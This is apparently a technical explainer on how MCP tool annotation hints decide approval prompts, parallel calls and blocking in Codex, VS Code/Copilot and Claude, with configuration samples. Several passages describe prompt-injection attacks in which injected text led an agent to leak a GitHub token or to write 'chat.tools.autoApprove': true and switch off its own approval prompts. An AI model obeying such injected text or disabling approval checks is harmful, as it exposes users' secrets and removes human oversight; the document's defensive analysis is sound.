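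The code that calls the approval function also matters, because it could handle missing hints before the function runs. This calling code appears in Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor* (#13936), a later OpenAI change. Codex first checks whether the server sent any annotations for the tool. If it sent none, Codex skips the function and records that the call needs no approval. If it sent an annotations object that contains only a display title, Codex runs the function, which finds no hints and also returns that no approval is needed. As of that change, a tool without hints ran in the default mode without a prompt in both cases.

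Codex asked for approval before running a `delete_project` tool if the server's author had labelled it `destructiveHint: true`, but not if the author had published the same tool with no labels. Under the MCP specification the two cases are equivalent, because `destructiveHint` defaults to `true`.

Codex also distinguished between tools that the specification treats as identical. It ran a tool with only `openWorldHint: true` without a prompt, but asked the user if the server also sent `readOnlyHint: false`, which is the default value. The Go development kit always sends `readOnlyHint: false`, so the choice of development kit could determine whether the user saw a prompt.

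Filling in the defaults before calling the function would not have been a good fix. It would have worked reasonably well with the function from before February, raising the number of combinations that cause a prompt from 5 to 16. With the newer function, 22 combinations would cause a prompt, and Codex would start asking about ordinary read-only tools. For example, `search_issues` has `readOnlyHint: true` and no `destructiveHint`. The default would set the missing hint to true, and the newer function asks about any tool marked destructive.

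A workable version would take the steps in a different order:

1. If `destructiveHint` is explicitly true, ask.
2. If `readOnlyHint` is true, run the call.
3. Otherwise fill the gaps with the defaults, and ask if the tool is now destructive or open-world.

That version would ask in 19 of the 27 cases. It would run a tool without asking if the tool is read-only and not labeled destructive, or if it is explicitly labeled both additive and closed, like `add_comment`.

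### Headless runs and the dispute over unannotated tools

Developers often run Codex from a script with the command `codex exec`. In these "headless" runs, nobody is present to answer an approval prompt. Developers rarely ran into this problem while unannotated tools needed no approval.

In 2026, headless runs began to fail with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call", although no user had cancelled anything. One report, *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, came from a developer who saw the failure with a custom server. The search tool on OpenAI's own documentation server failed in the same way, so the developer concluded that the custom server was not at fault. The developer argued that a read-only tool should work in both the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, or that Codex should at least report the real restriction in its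 error message.

Codex most likely required approval for the call and, with no user available to give it, recorded the missing answer as a refusal. The pattern in the thread's title fits this explanation. In the code of #13936, the default mode skips the approval check when Codex has full access to the machine, so an approval problem would appear under the two restricted settings but not under full access. A sandbox fault could produce the same pattern, but it would be strange for Codex to report such a fault as a cancellation by the user.

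Pull request #16632 proposed a fix for the headless failures. According to the pull request, the default mode was not letting unannotated tools run. This contradicts the code in #13936, which let them run. The pull request was closed on 13 May 2026 without being merged.

Both behaviours can cause problems. If Codex asks about unannotated tools, scripts that worked for months can break because the tools lack labels that the scripts' writers have never heard of, and the message misleads them about the cause. If it doesn't ask, a tool that deletes records can run without anyone's approval just because its server didn't annotate it. The specification supports asking, but its advice doesn't help with the scripts because it assumes that someone is present who can deny a call.

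Since nobody merged the fix, current versions of Codex most likely still ask about an unannotated tool in the default mode. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can request approval for app tools that "advertise side effects", but this doesn't settle how it treats tools without hints. Vaughan's July article includes a table in which the default mode runs unannotated tools, which matches the code from before the dispute, but Vaughan also writes there that Codex treats such tools as requiring approval.

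The difference matters for anyone who follows his advice to keep the default mode and turn off prompts in automated pipelines. If the default mode now requires approval for unannotated tools, that combination risks the failure that users reported. For a script, it is safer to approve each tool it needs by name in the configuration.

### Four approval modes

A setting called the approval mode determines how much the hints matter. It is separate from the similarly named approval policy for shell commands. The mode has four values.

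| Mode | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| `auto` (default) | Asks if `requires_mcp_tool_approval` returns yes |
| `prompt` | Asks about every tool, whatever its hints |
| `approve` | Runs calls without asking, unless a safety monitor objects |
| `writes` | Runs read-only tools and asks about all others |

Users can set a mode for one tool or for a whole server. OpenAI extended the server-wide setting to custom MCP servers on 16 April 2026; apps linked through ChatGPT already had it. According to *Configuration* (2026), a page in the Codex repository, the setting for a single tool comes first, then the server's default, and then `auto`. A user of the issue tracker could write:

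```toml
[mcp_servers.tracker]
command = "tracker-server"
default_tools_approval_mode = "writes"

[mcp_servers.tracker.tools.add_comment]
approval_mode = "approve"
```

Codex would then search and post comments without asking, but ask before deleting a project. The function has no input for how much the user trusts a server, so users express that trust through these settings. A user might choose `prompt` for a server found on the internet and `auto` for one their company wrote.

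#### Auto and its exceptions

In `auto`, hints determine whether Codex shows the user a dialog. OpenAI's reference for plugin developers understates this role, describing hints as affecting only how ChatGPT or Codex frames a call to the user.

The documentation overstates the rule in another place. According to OpenAI, a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only hint. In the function, a destructive annotation does override a read-only hint, but the code of #13936 has an exception to the approval requirement: `auto` runs every tool without a prompt when Codex has full access. The same documentation page describes full access as a setting with no sandbox and no approvals, and advises against it.

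#### Approve and the safety monitor

With `approve`, Codex originally ran the call without checking anything. Since #13936, it checks the hints first. If the function returns no, the call runs as before. If it returns yes, Codex sends the call to a safety monitor on OpenAI's servers, along with the user's messages, Codex's final answers, its latest tool call and its latest reasoning in encrypted form. The monitor can let the call run, block it, or have Codex ask the user.

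The hints therefore matter even when the user has approved everything. In #13936's code, a call to `delete_project` goes to the monitor if the tool is labelled destructive, but not if it has no labels.

Codex also runs the call without this check if the monitor can't be reached within 30 seconds, returns an error or sends a reply that Codex can't interpret. The same normally happens if the user has not signed in with a ChatGPT account. If Auto-review, the separate feature in which a second model answers approval prompts, fails, Codex refuses the call. This difference makes sense because the monitor is an extra check on calls the user has already approved, whereas Auto-review takes the place of the user's approval.

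#### Writes

`writes` is the newest mode. OpenAI merged it as pull request #30482 on 7 July 2026, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) dates its release to 9 July. It uses almost the same distinction as ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" level. Tools with `readOnlyHint: true` run without a prompt, and all other tools cause one, including those without hints. That brings the number of hint combinations that cause a prompt close to the 18 in the last column of the truth table. The number is 21 if an explicit `destructiveHint: true` still overrides a read-only label, as Vaughan describes.

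In practice, `writes` differs from `auto` in how it treats tools that make mild changes. `add_comment` is labelled as additive and closed, so it runs without a prompt in `auto` but triggers one in `writes`. `writes` also has a definite rule for unannotated tools, so it is the better choice for a user who wants to see every change and doesn't know how well a server's tools are labelled.

In `auto` mode, a user can approve a tool once and skip later prompts for it, but according to Vaughan, `writes` mode removes the options for doing so from the dialog, and Codex asks each time. An assistant that adds comments to link a dozen duplicate issues would trigger a dozen dialogs. Setting `add_comment` to `approve`, as in the configuration above, avoids these dialogs without exempting `delete_project` from approval.

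Independent guides describe the modes inconsistently. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed `approve` as a third mode in April, and `auto` has used each tool's own hints since before the February change. But Vaughan writes that before July, Codex offered only `prompt` and `auto`, and that both treated all of a server's tools alike. The mode for full trust is `approve`, since under `auto` Codex still asks about tools labelled destructive. One of Vaughan's sample configurations nevertheless sets the GitHub app to `auto`, with a comment that this trusts its tools fully.

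Vaughan's *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* also recommends combining `writes` with a read-only sandbox for code review, on the grounds that the sandbox blocks writes at the operating-system level. This is true of commands Codex runs on the user's machine, but the sandbox doesn't cover tools that run on a remote server. If one of those tools is mislabelled `readOnlyHint: true`, it could delete data without a dialog appearing or the sandbox blocking it.

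### What a saved approval covers

When Codex asks about a call in `auto`, the dialog can offer to allow it once, allow it for this session, allow it permanently, or cancel it. If the user allows a tool for the session, Codex stores the approval under a key made up of the server, the connector and the tool. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) traces this key to pull request #10584.

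Because the server is part of the key, approving `search` on the tracker does not approve a `search` tool on another server. The names of custom servers come from the user's configuration file, so a server can't get another server's approvals by reporting the same name.

The key includes the connector because Codex reaches all of a user's ChatGPT apps through a single server called `codex_apps`. Without it, a calendar app and a mail app that both offered a `search` tool would share one approval. Custom servers have no connector, and in February 2026 OpenAI changed the key so that Codex could remember approvals for them too. The same change made the dialog name the custom server instead of saying "this app".

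The key contains neither the arguments nor the hints. A user who allows `send_email` for the session after checking one message to a colleague has also allowed messages to anyone else. If a server changes a tool's hints during the session, say from additive to destructive, the key stays the same, so it wouldn't cause Codex to ask again.

Even so, a session approval in Codex is much narrower than "Always allow" in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes as covering a connected account. In Codex, approving `add_comment` doesn't approve `delete_project`.

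### Blocking tools by their hints

Codex can also use the hints to block tools. The settings `destructive_enabled` and `open_world_enabled` apply to ChatGPT apps, either to all of them or to one at a time. OpenAI says they allow or block tools that have `destructive_hint` or `open_world_hint` set to true. With `destructive_enabled = false`, Codex blocks `delete_project` without giving the user a chance to allow the call. Vaughan interprets the setting the same way.

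Blocking by hint is convenient because one line covers every app, including tools that an app adds later. But it depends entirely on the labels. If "advertise" is meant literally, the server must have sent the hint, so a destructive tool without labels would stay available. Setting `open_world_enabled = false` would block both `send_email` and `fetch_page`, even though `fetch_page` only reads.

OpenAI's reference lists no such switches for custom servers, but users can list permitted and forbidden tools by name. This takes more work, but it doesn't depend on the server labeling its tools correctly. A list of permitted tools also blocks any dangerous tool the server adds later, which a list of forbidden tools would miss.

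### Running read-only calls in parallel

Separately from approval, Codex also uses `readOnlyHint` to decide whether MCP calls can run at the same time. Normally it runs them one after another. If the model searches the tracker for "login error", "timeout" and "password reset", and each search takes two seconds, running them one after another takes six seconds, while running them at the same time takes about two.

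Running calls in parallel is risky when they change shared data. If two calls each read the same issue, add a line to its description and write the result back, the second write can erase the first call's line. Searches don't interfere this way because they don't change the data.

In April 2026, *Configuration* described one way to permit parallel calls, a setting named `supports_parallel_tool_calls` that applies to all of a server's tools. The setting suits a documentation server that has only search tools. It would be a mistake for the issue tracker because it would also permit parallel calls to `add_comment` and `delete_project`. By late May, according to Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026), Codex also ran a tool's calls in parallel if the tool had `readOnlyHint: true`, even without the server-wide setting. The tracker's searches could then run in parallel while calls to its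 other tools ran one at a time.

Tools without hints stay in the queue, because here Codex follows the specification's default and assumes that they may change something. This caution has little downside, since a harmless tool just runs a bit later and no script fails as a result.

In `auto` mode, Codex uses the read-only hint to help decide whether to ask the user. A tool with `openWorldHint: true` and no destructive label runs without a prompt if it is marked read-only, but causes a prompt if it is marked as not read-only. Vaughan's statement that the hint "only triggers concurrent dispatch" was therefore already inaccurate in May. Codex still applies the hint separately to approval and to parallel calls. In `prompt` mode, for example, `search_issues` qualifies for parallel calls, but Codex asks the user before running it.

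### The seven sample tools in Codex

The table shows the results of applying the two versions of the function and the `writes` mode to the sample tools, assuming that Codex does not have full access and the user has saved no approvals.

| Tool | `auto` before #12353 | `auto` after #12353 | `writes` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `fetch_page` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `add_comment` | Runs | Runs | Asks |
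| `send_email` | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_project` | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `sync_data` | Runs | Ran at first; now probably asks | Asks |
| `purge_cache` | Runs | Asks | Probably asks |

With `prompt`, Codex would ask about all seven tools. With `approve`, it would let all seven run unless the safety monitor intervened, which it could do for `send_email`, `delete_project` and `purge_cache`, and perhaps now for `sync_data`.

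`auto` treats `add_comment` and `send_email` differently only because their `openWorldHint` values differ; their other hints are identical. A host that looked only at `readOnlyHint` would treat the two tools alike, and one that looked only at `destructiveHint` would send the email without asking. The result seems right for these two tools, but the rule gives a lot of weight to the hint that tool authors find hardest to set. If the issue tracker's developers considered it an outside system and set `openWorldHint: true` on `add_comment`, Codex would ask before every comment.

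`openWorldHint` has no effect for `fetch_page`, because neither version of the function uses it once a tool is marked read-only. Codex would therefore request a web page without asking the user, even if the address contained a customer's details.

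## VS Code and GitHub Copilot: read-only tools, saved approvals and a change of runtime

If Codex asks the user about an MCP call, it does so before sending the call. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can also ask afterwards, before the model reads the tool's result. GitHub Copilot, the AI assistant in VS Code, has two runtimes with different rules. In the older one, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, `readOnlyHint: true` removes the prompt before a call and `openWorldHint` affects the review of its result, but `destructiveHint` has no documented effect. In the newer one, `readOnlyHint` probably still removes prompts, but according to the documentation, server authors should not rely on it.

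VS Code calls such a runtime a "harness". VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* explains that the harness connects the model to its tools and coordinates calls and approvals, so the approval rules may change when the user switches harnesses but not when they only switch models. The older runtime is the Local harness and the newer one is the Copilot harness. Despite their names, both can run on the user's own computer. VS Code also offers Claude and Codex sessions, which have their own permission settings.

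### Approval before the call and approval of the result

For Local sessions, VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* says only that `readOnlyHint` "affects default pre-execution confirmation". According to Dumbris, VS Code runs tools marked `readOnlyHint: true` without a confirmation dialog and shows one for every other tool. An unannotated tool therefore triggers a dialog, in line with the specification's default. ChatGPT's developer mode followed the same rule in 2025.

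Since `destructiveHint` has no documented effect, `add_comment` and `delete_project` lead to the same kind of dialog. It shows the tool's name and inputs, and the user has to tell from those whether the call adds a comment or deletes a project. In Local sessions, the user can sometimes edit the inputs before allowing the call.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, written by a security researcher who tested Copilot in May 2025, conflicts with this rule. It says that VS Code always asks before running tools from MCP servers. Yet in the first attack it describes, the agent read a malicious GitHub issue and then leaked a secret, both without asking the user to confirm. If the agent read the issue through GitHub's MCP server, as in the article's introductory example, VS Code must have allowed that call without asking, either because the tool was read-only or because the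 researcher had approved it earlier. The newer documentation is the better guide to how Local sessions work now.

The second approval decides whether the tool's result may enter the conversation. It protects the user from what the model may do after reading the result, rather than from what the tool itself does. Suppose the model calls `fetch_page`. The tool is read-only, so VS Code sends the request without asking. The page contains a hidden instruction to email the team's open issues to a stranger. If VS Code shows the result to the user first, the user can keep that instruction from reaching the model.

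As Nuri observed, `openWorldHint` affects this second approval only when it is explicitly true. VS Code therefore applies one of the specification's defaults and ignores another. It asks before running the unannotated `sync_data` because the tool may change something, but doesn't treat it as a tool that may return text written by a stranger.

The attack from May 2025 shows what each approval can prevent. The malicious issue told the model to read a file containing the user's GitHub token and then open a web address with the token in it. The attack needed only read operations. VS Code's own web tool skipped its confirmation for trusted sites, and a faulty check accepted an attacker's address because it contained the text ".github.com" after the domain name. The user could have stopped the attack by reviewing the issue's text before it reached the model, but reviewing the fetched web page would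 have been too late because the request had already sent the token.

GitHub and the VS Code team fixed the fault by separating the web tool from the list of trusted domains and asking the user before the tool contacted an unfamiliar address. By November 2026 the list was back in use, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. In Local sessions, a request to a trusted domain needs no approval, but the user still reviews the response unless they have also approved responses from that domain.

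VS Code's documentation doesn't describe a separate check that a server is trustworthy before the editor acts on its hints. The security guidance says that servers configured inside a project inherit the trust the user gives the project and can start without another dialog. Someone who downloads a stranger's repository and marks it as trusted may therefore also start a stranger's server, and in a Local session, tools that server marks `readOnlyHint: true` would run without a prompt. The documentation recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode and reading their server configuration first.

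### What a user can approve in advance

The choices in the approval dialog date back to at least April 2025. At that time, Copilot's agent asked by default before it ran an MCP tool and let the user extend the approval to the session, the workspace or all future use (Wullems, 2025). VS Code has since added a separate screen, Manage Tool Approval, where users can approve a whole server.

| Scope | What it covers | Where it is available |
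|---|---|---|
| Once | The current call | Both harnesses |
| Session | Later calls in the same session | Both harnesses |
| Workspace | Later calls in the same project | Local sessions, for some tools |
| Always | Later sessions too | Both harnesses, depending on the tool |
| Whole server | Every tool from one MCP server | Manage Tool Approval |

Closing the window doesn't withdraw a session approval in the Copilot harness, and the approval can still apply when the user resumes the session days later.

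Manage Tool Approval has separate checkboxes for letting a tool run "without approval" and for letting its output into the conversation "without reviewing result". A user could let `fetch_page` run without approval and still review every page it returns. The checkboxes for a whole server are riskier. Ticking "without approval" for the issue tracker covers `delete_project` as well as the searches, and VS Code's documentation mentions no exception for tools labelled destructive.

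In Copilot sessions, the saved approvals for built-in tools are narrower. If the user approves `npm run build` as a prefix, the agent can add arguments to it but can't run unrelated commands. An approval for a website covers the displayed host but not its subdomains. Approvals to read and to edit a file are separate. An MCP tool has no such natural boundary, because VS Code can't determine which of its arguments matter.

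Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, uses the same runtime and offers another scope for MCP tool approvals. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a user can tell it not to ask again in the current repository, or in the current directory if there is no repository. It saves that choice in a file, so the approval still applies in the next session.

#### The setting that rules out auto-approval

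A user can set a tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval` so that VS Code always asks for approval and the dialog offers no way to save it. For the issue tracker, `delete_project` would be the obvious tool to restrict, and the user could still permanently approve the others. Companies can impose the same restriction on their employees' machines.

VS Code's security guidance says that when a company's policy makes a tool ineligible for automatic approval, a Copilot session doesn't necessarily ask a person to confirm each call. This contradicts the setting's description, which says every call requires manual approval. The guidance is specific to Copilot sessions, so it is safer to follow there.

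#### The setting that approves everything

The setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` removes the prompts in every workspace. In 2025, when it was called `chat.tools.autoApprove`, Wullems advised against using it. To remove prompts for one session only, the user can choose the permission level "Allow all" or type `/yolo`. VS Code shows a warning the first time a user turns on the global setting or chooses "Allow all".

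GitHub's article describes an attack, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in 2025, that turns on such a setting. Malicious text made the agent write `"chat.tools.autoApprove": true` into the project's settings file. VS Code displayed the edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but had already saved the file, so the setting turned off approval prompts before the user could react. VS Code's developers responded by requiring confirmation for edits to sensitive files. This protection doesn't reliably catch changes the agent makes through terminal commands, and the modes that approve everything can bypass it.

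In VS Code's Agents window, a user can have the agent work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files. These sessions always use "Allow all", so no prompts appear, whatever the tool's hints or the user's usual settings. Like Codex's sandbox, the worktree doesn't protect outside services, so a call to `delete_project` deletes the real project on the service.

### From the Local harness to the Copilot harness

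The Local harness runs inside the editor window, so the agent stops when the window closes. The Copilot harness runs in a separate process and can keep working after that. Microsoft's main argument for the change, in VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*, is that VS Code, Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app now share a runtime and behave more alike.

The move to the new runtime began before Microsoft set an end date for the old one. With the March releases, MCP servers configured in VS Code started working in Copilot CLI sessions (GitHub, 2026). The Copilot harness now reads its own configuration files, and VS Code can forward eligible servers from the older files. Forwarding does not change the server or its hints, but the Copilot harness does not apply the Local harness's approval behaviour.

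If a company's policy requires the Copilot harness, opening an old Local conversation can move it and its history there without the user choosing to switch. The chat's title shows which harness it uses and is worth checking before relying on the settings above.

Users can keep the Local harness until February 2027 through three experimental settings, unless their employer forbids it. Administrators have been able to keep it as the default since VS Code 1.142 and to prohibit it since version 1.143. Local sessions don't enforce some of the sandbox and permission rules that administrators can set for Copilot sessions, so an administrator who prefers the Local harness for its documented treatment of hints would have to give up those rules.

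A new Copilot session starts with "Manual permissions", under which the user confirms any tool call that VS Code has not already approved. "Assisted permissions" passes each call to a second model for a decision, and "Allow all" lets every call run without review. In a mode called Autopilot, the agent continues until it considers the task finished. VS Code's documentation is inconsistent about whether this mode also changes permissions. Autopilot approves all tools according to the approvals page, but according to the security guidance, in Copilot sessions it controls whether the agent keeps working, not the permission level. Until Microsoft clears this up, avoiding Autopilot is the safer choice for a user who wants to keep the prompts.

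### Whether the hints still count in Copilot sessions

Many calls still run without a prompt under "Manual permissions". VS Code's *Use tools with agents* lists the permission level, saved approvals and "runtime decisions" as factors in whether a prompt appears. Runtime decisions are the hardest to predict, because the user doesn't make them or see a rule for them.

Terminal commands are the clearest example. In VS Code's settings, a user can require approval for `cat`, which prints a file's contents, by writing a rule that sets it to `false`. When VS Code evaluates the rules, `false` takes precedence over `true` and over a session approval. But in a Copilot session, the runtime can approve a command it classifies as read-only before it checks the user's rules. If it classifies `cat` as read-only, the command runs without a prompt despite the user's rule. The same can happen to any command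 that runs inside a sandbox.

This exception doesn't answer the question about MCP tools, because the runtime can classify a terminal command from its text, but for an MCP tool it has only the server's description and hints. The exception does suggest that the runtime applies its own read-only classification before the user's rules. If the same order applies to MCP tools, a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` could run even if the user had ruled out auto-approval for it. That would fit the security guidance's warning about ineligible tools, though Microsoft doesn't give this as the reason for the warning.

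VS Code's documentation says little about the hints. The approvals page of November 2026 covers permission levels, tools, websites and terminal commands at length but never mentions `readOnlyHint`. VS Code's advice to server authors says that approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and existing approvals, and that authors should not assume `readOnlyHint` bypasses it. The same page adds that annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". Read strictly, this means that the hint isn't guaranteed to bypass approval, though it may still have an effect.

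Better evidence comes from GitHub's own MCP server, which gives agents access to issues, pull requests and code. Issue #2483 in its repository dealt with approval prompts for tools that only read data. The prompts appeared because GitHub's agent runtime converted a missing hint to `false`, and its permission check approved a tool automatically only if the value was `true`. A read-only tool whose author had forgotten the hint therefore triggered the same approval prompt as a tool that changes something.

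This is probably the runtime that VS Code shares with Copilot's other products. If so, `readOnlyHint` still removed prompts in the Copilot harness in the first half of 2026. The check also followed the specification's default for missing hints, as the Local harness does. GitHub's developers considered treating a missing hint as read-only, but rejected the idea because it would have let too many tools run. They chose to correct the labels on the server instead.

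In a follow-up with commits dated 29 May, jluocsa (2026) proposed a test to keep the labels complete. GitHub's server is written in Go, where an unset true-or-false field contains `false`, so a test that examines the running program can't distinguish a deliberate `false` from a forgotten field. The existing test could confirm only that a tool had some annotations. The new one reads the source code and fails if any tool's definition omits `ReadOnlyHint`. All 97 definitions passed. When jluocsa removed the hint from `issue_read` as a trial, the test reported the file, line and tool name.

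The test can't check whether a hint is accurate, so a read-only tool marked `false` by mistake would pass, and the app would keep asking users for approval. But leaving out the hint is the more common error, and Taylor's dev.to server had the same problem in ChatGPT.

The outlook for `openWorldHint` is worse. With Copilot's built-in web tool, the user approves only the address and can't separately review the page before the model reads it. VS Code documents the hint's effect on results only for Local sessions and tells authors not to expect it elsewhere. The approvals page still lists the option to let results in "without reviewing" and doesn't limit it to one harness, so some form of review may survive. For now, though, a user who moves from Local to Copilot will probably lose the second approval.

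### The cloud agent never asks

GitHub also runs a Copilot agent on its own servers. A developer assigns it an issue, and it later opens a pull request with a proposed solution. No user is there to answer prompts while it works, and GitHub's documentation warns that the agent uses MCP tools without asking for approval.

The decision therefore moves from the moment of the call to the moment when a repository administrator connects the server. Each server's configuration must have a `tools` entry listing the tools that the agent may use, and GitHub strongly recommends listing specific read-only ones. For the issue tracker, that could look like this:

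```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "type": "local",
      "command": "tracker-server",
      "args": [],
      "tools": ["search_issues"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent can then search the tracker but can't comment on an issue or delete a project. The list identifies tools by name. An administrator may use the hints to draw it up, but a server can't get `delete_project` onto the list by changing the tool's hints. Tools that the server adds later don't become available automatically.

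An administrator can also write `"*"`, which enables every tool on the server. GitHub's sample configurations for Notion, Azure, Cloudflare and Atlassian all do this, despite the advice a few paragraphs earlier. Only the Azure DevOps sample names individual tools, and those are for reading work items. People tend to copy samples, which may make the advice less influential.

Limiting the list to read-only tools doesn't make the agent completely safe either. If the administrator added `fetch_page`, which is correctly marked `readOnlyHint: true`, the agent would have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", as in the leak of May 2025. A VS Code user might catch the request in a dialog, but the cloud agent doesn't show one. The same list applies to Copilot's automated code review unless the administrator turns off MCP tools there.

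GitHub's own server, which the cloud agent can use by default, has a stronger safeguard than tool labels. It connects with an access token that gives read-only access to the current repository. If the agent tried to change something, GitHub's systems would refuse, regardless of the tool's label.

### GitHub's read-only mode

Users who connect to GitHub's MCP server from an editor or another application can turn on its read-only mode by adding `/readonly` to the server's address. This limits the tool list to tools annotated as read-only. The hint therefore determines which tools are available, and the host never has to ask the user about a write because the model has no tools that write. Hungerford and colleagues, on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, called the mode the closest thing in production to letting users filter tools by their hints.

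Only 17% of users enable read-only mode, according to a figure that Dumbris attributes to Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team, although turning it on takes one word. The other 83% aren't necessarily careless. Many people connect the server so that an agent can open pull requests and comment on issues, which read-only mode would prevent. Others may rely on the host's prompts or on a token with limited rights. The low figure more likely means that a choice between all writes and none suits few people, and that most users need the host to handle writes one at a time.

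### The seven sample tools in VS Code

The table assumes default settings and no saved approvals. The last column also assumes that the Copilot harness still uses the permission check from issue #2483.

| Tool | Local: before the call | Local: review of the result | Copilot, "Manual permissions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Runs | No | Runs |
| `fetch_page` | Runs | Yes | Runs |
| `add_comment` | Asks | No | Asks |
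| `send_email` | Asks | Yes | Asks |
| `delete_project` | Asks | No | Asks |
| `sync_data` | Asks | No | Asks |
| `purge_cache` | Runs | No | Runs |

Both harnesses run `purge_cache` without asking the user because they consider only its read-only label, whereas Codex now asks first. For `add_comment`, VS Code asks about each comment, as Codex does in `writes` mode, but VS Code lets the user save an approval from the dialog. Codex in its default mode runs `add_comment` without asking.

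The review of results partly covers the wrong tools. `send_email` usually returns a short confirmation that the message was sent, so the user gains little from reading it. Users aren't asked to review the results of `search_issues`, because its author labelled the tracker a closed system, but the May 2025 attack arrived through the text of an issue.

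## Claude's apps and Claude Code: hints that sort tools and rules that decide

Anthropic uses the hints differently in its two main products. In the Claude apps for web, desktop and mobile, hints sort a server's tools into groups and probably also set the default for whether Claude asks before a call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, `readOnlyHint` lets calls run in parallel but has no documented effect on approval prompts. Claude Code follows rules that name tools or servers, and a permission mode covers any call that no rule matches.

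### How the Claude apps group a server's tools

Anthropic uses the term "connector" for an MCP server that someone has added to Claude. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* describes a list called Tool permissions in each connector's settings. Claude sorts the tools in this list by type, for example into read-only tools and write/delete tools. Each group, and each tool within it, can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

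Individual users also have a version of the list that Anthropic describes for company administrators. Rentman, which makes software for managing equipment, projects and crews, explains it to customers who connect their accounts to Claude. Its connector has 55 tools, and a user can allow the contacts tool while requiring approval for the invoices tool. Claude saves these choices separately for each account, so two colleagues with the same connector may see different prompts.

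A saved approval can therefore be narrower in Claude than in ChatGPT, where "Always allow" covers a connected account. A Claude user can set `add_comment` to "Always allow" and leave `delete_project` on "Needs approval". But Claude also has a menu that applies one setting to the whole connector, and a Rentman customer who picks "Allow all" there approves all 55 tools.

Anthropic's help page doesn't explain how Claude groups tools, but it almost certainly uses the hints. Anthropic says in its criteria for connector authors that the hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude". A user, the developer jhb-dev, described the same behaviour in *MCP plugin*, and asked for hints on the tools that a plugin for the content management system Payload generates because Claude used hints to group tools and to decide when a call needed confirmation. Anthropic also couldn't sort every tool by hand, since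 users can connect Claude to servers that Anthropic has never seen.

Where Claude puts a tool without hints is less clear. According to jhb-dev's request, Claude treated all of Payload's unannotated tools alike, whether they found records or deleted them, but jhb-dev doesn't say which group they were in. Under the specification's defaults they would belong with the write/delete tools, but Claude may have a separate group for them. A user who connects an unfamiliar server can check which tools are in each group before setting any group to "Always allow".

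Tools that only add data are another borderline case. Under the specification, a developer would set `destructiveHint` to false for `add_comment` because it only adds data. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an introduction for developers, defines the hint as meaning that a tool can modify or delete data, so a developer who had read that page could reasonably set it to true. The name "write/delete" suggests that the tool ends up in the same group either way.

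### Whether a hint alone removes a prompt

Anthropic's criteria for connector authors come closest to an answer: "Read-only tools can run without per-call confirmation, and destructive tools always prompt." The first half could mean that read-only tools are set to "Always allow" by default, or only that users can choose that setting. The default is the more likely meaning, because the sentence explains how hints determine automatic permissions. If so, `readOnlyHint: true` removes the prompt without the user doing anything.

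The second half can't be true for every account, since "Always allow" is also available for write and delete tools. It probably describes how destructive tools behave until someone changes the setting. Anthropic's help page doesn't give the initial setting for either group.

The default for writes is clearer in Cowork, a mode of the Claude apps for longer tasks. Anthropic says in its course for administrators that members confirm each write in Cowork unless a setting called "Allow 'Always allow' for connector tools" is on. With that setting off, a user has to approve each comment that Claude adds to the issue tracker.

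Anthropic doesn't describe any difference in how Claude treats hints from trusted and untrusted servers. Its connector directory labels some entries "Verified" after closer review and others "Community", but a connector's tools run the same way under either label. Users can also add custom connectors that Anthropic hasn't checked. Anthropic tells them to connect only to organisations they trust, so users decide whether to trust a server when they install it, as in ChatGPT and VS Code. If a custom server marked `delete_project` as read-only, Claude would presumably group it with read-only tools such as searches, and a user who had set that group to "Always allow" would get no prompt.

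### What an organisation can restrict

On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners can set the same three permissions for everyone who uses a connector, and members can't override them. An owner could let Claude search email but not send it, or read issues but not create them.

Anthropic's course recommends that most organisations start with read-only access. Its example is an invented company, Pluto, which gives every group read-only access to its shared drive and wiki. Pluto's engineers file tickets all day, so they also get write access to the ticket tracker, after the person responsible for data risk has agreed. But its payments engineers get only read access.

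An owner can make a connector read-only by setting its write and delete tools to "Blocked". If the hints determine the groups, this restriction is only as reliable as the hints. The connected service also sets limits, which don't depend on the hints. Claude normally acts with the member's own rights, so it can't delete a project that the member isn't allowed to delete. Custom connectors with a shared credential are an exception, because Claude can then access whatever that credential allows.

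### Claude Code's rules for MCP tools

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. In its permissions documentation, Anthropic explains that an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule causes a prompt, and a deny rule prevents the call. A rule for an MCP tool contains the server's name and usually the tool's name:

| Rule | Effect as an allow rule | Effect as an ask or deny rule |
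|---|---|---|
| `mcp__tracker__delete_project` | Covers one tool | Covers one tool |
| `mcp__tracker__get_*` | Covers the server's tools whose names start with `get_` | Same |
| `mcp__tracker__*` | Covers every tool on the server | Same |
| `mcp__*` | None, because Claude Code skips the rule | Covers every tool on every MCP server |

A user can block all MCP tools with one rule, but each allow rule has to name a server.

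Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A more specific rule doesn't take precedence over a broader one. The following settings let Claude use everything on the tracker but ask before it deletes a project:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__tracker__*"],
    "ask": ["mcp__tracker__delete_project"]
  }
}
```

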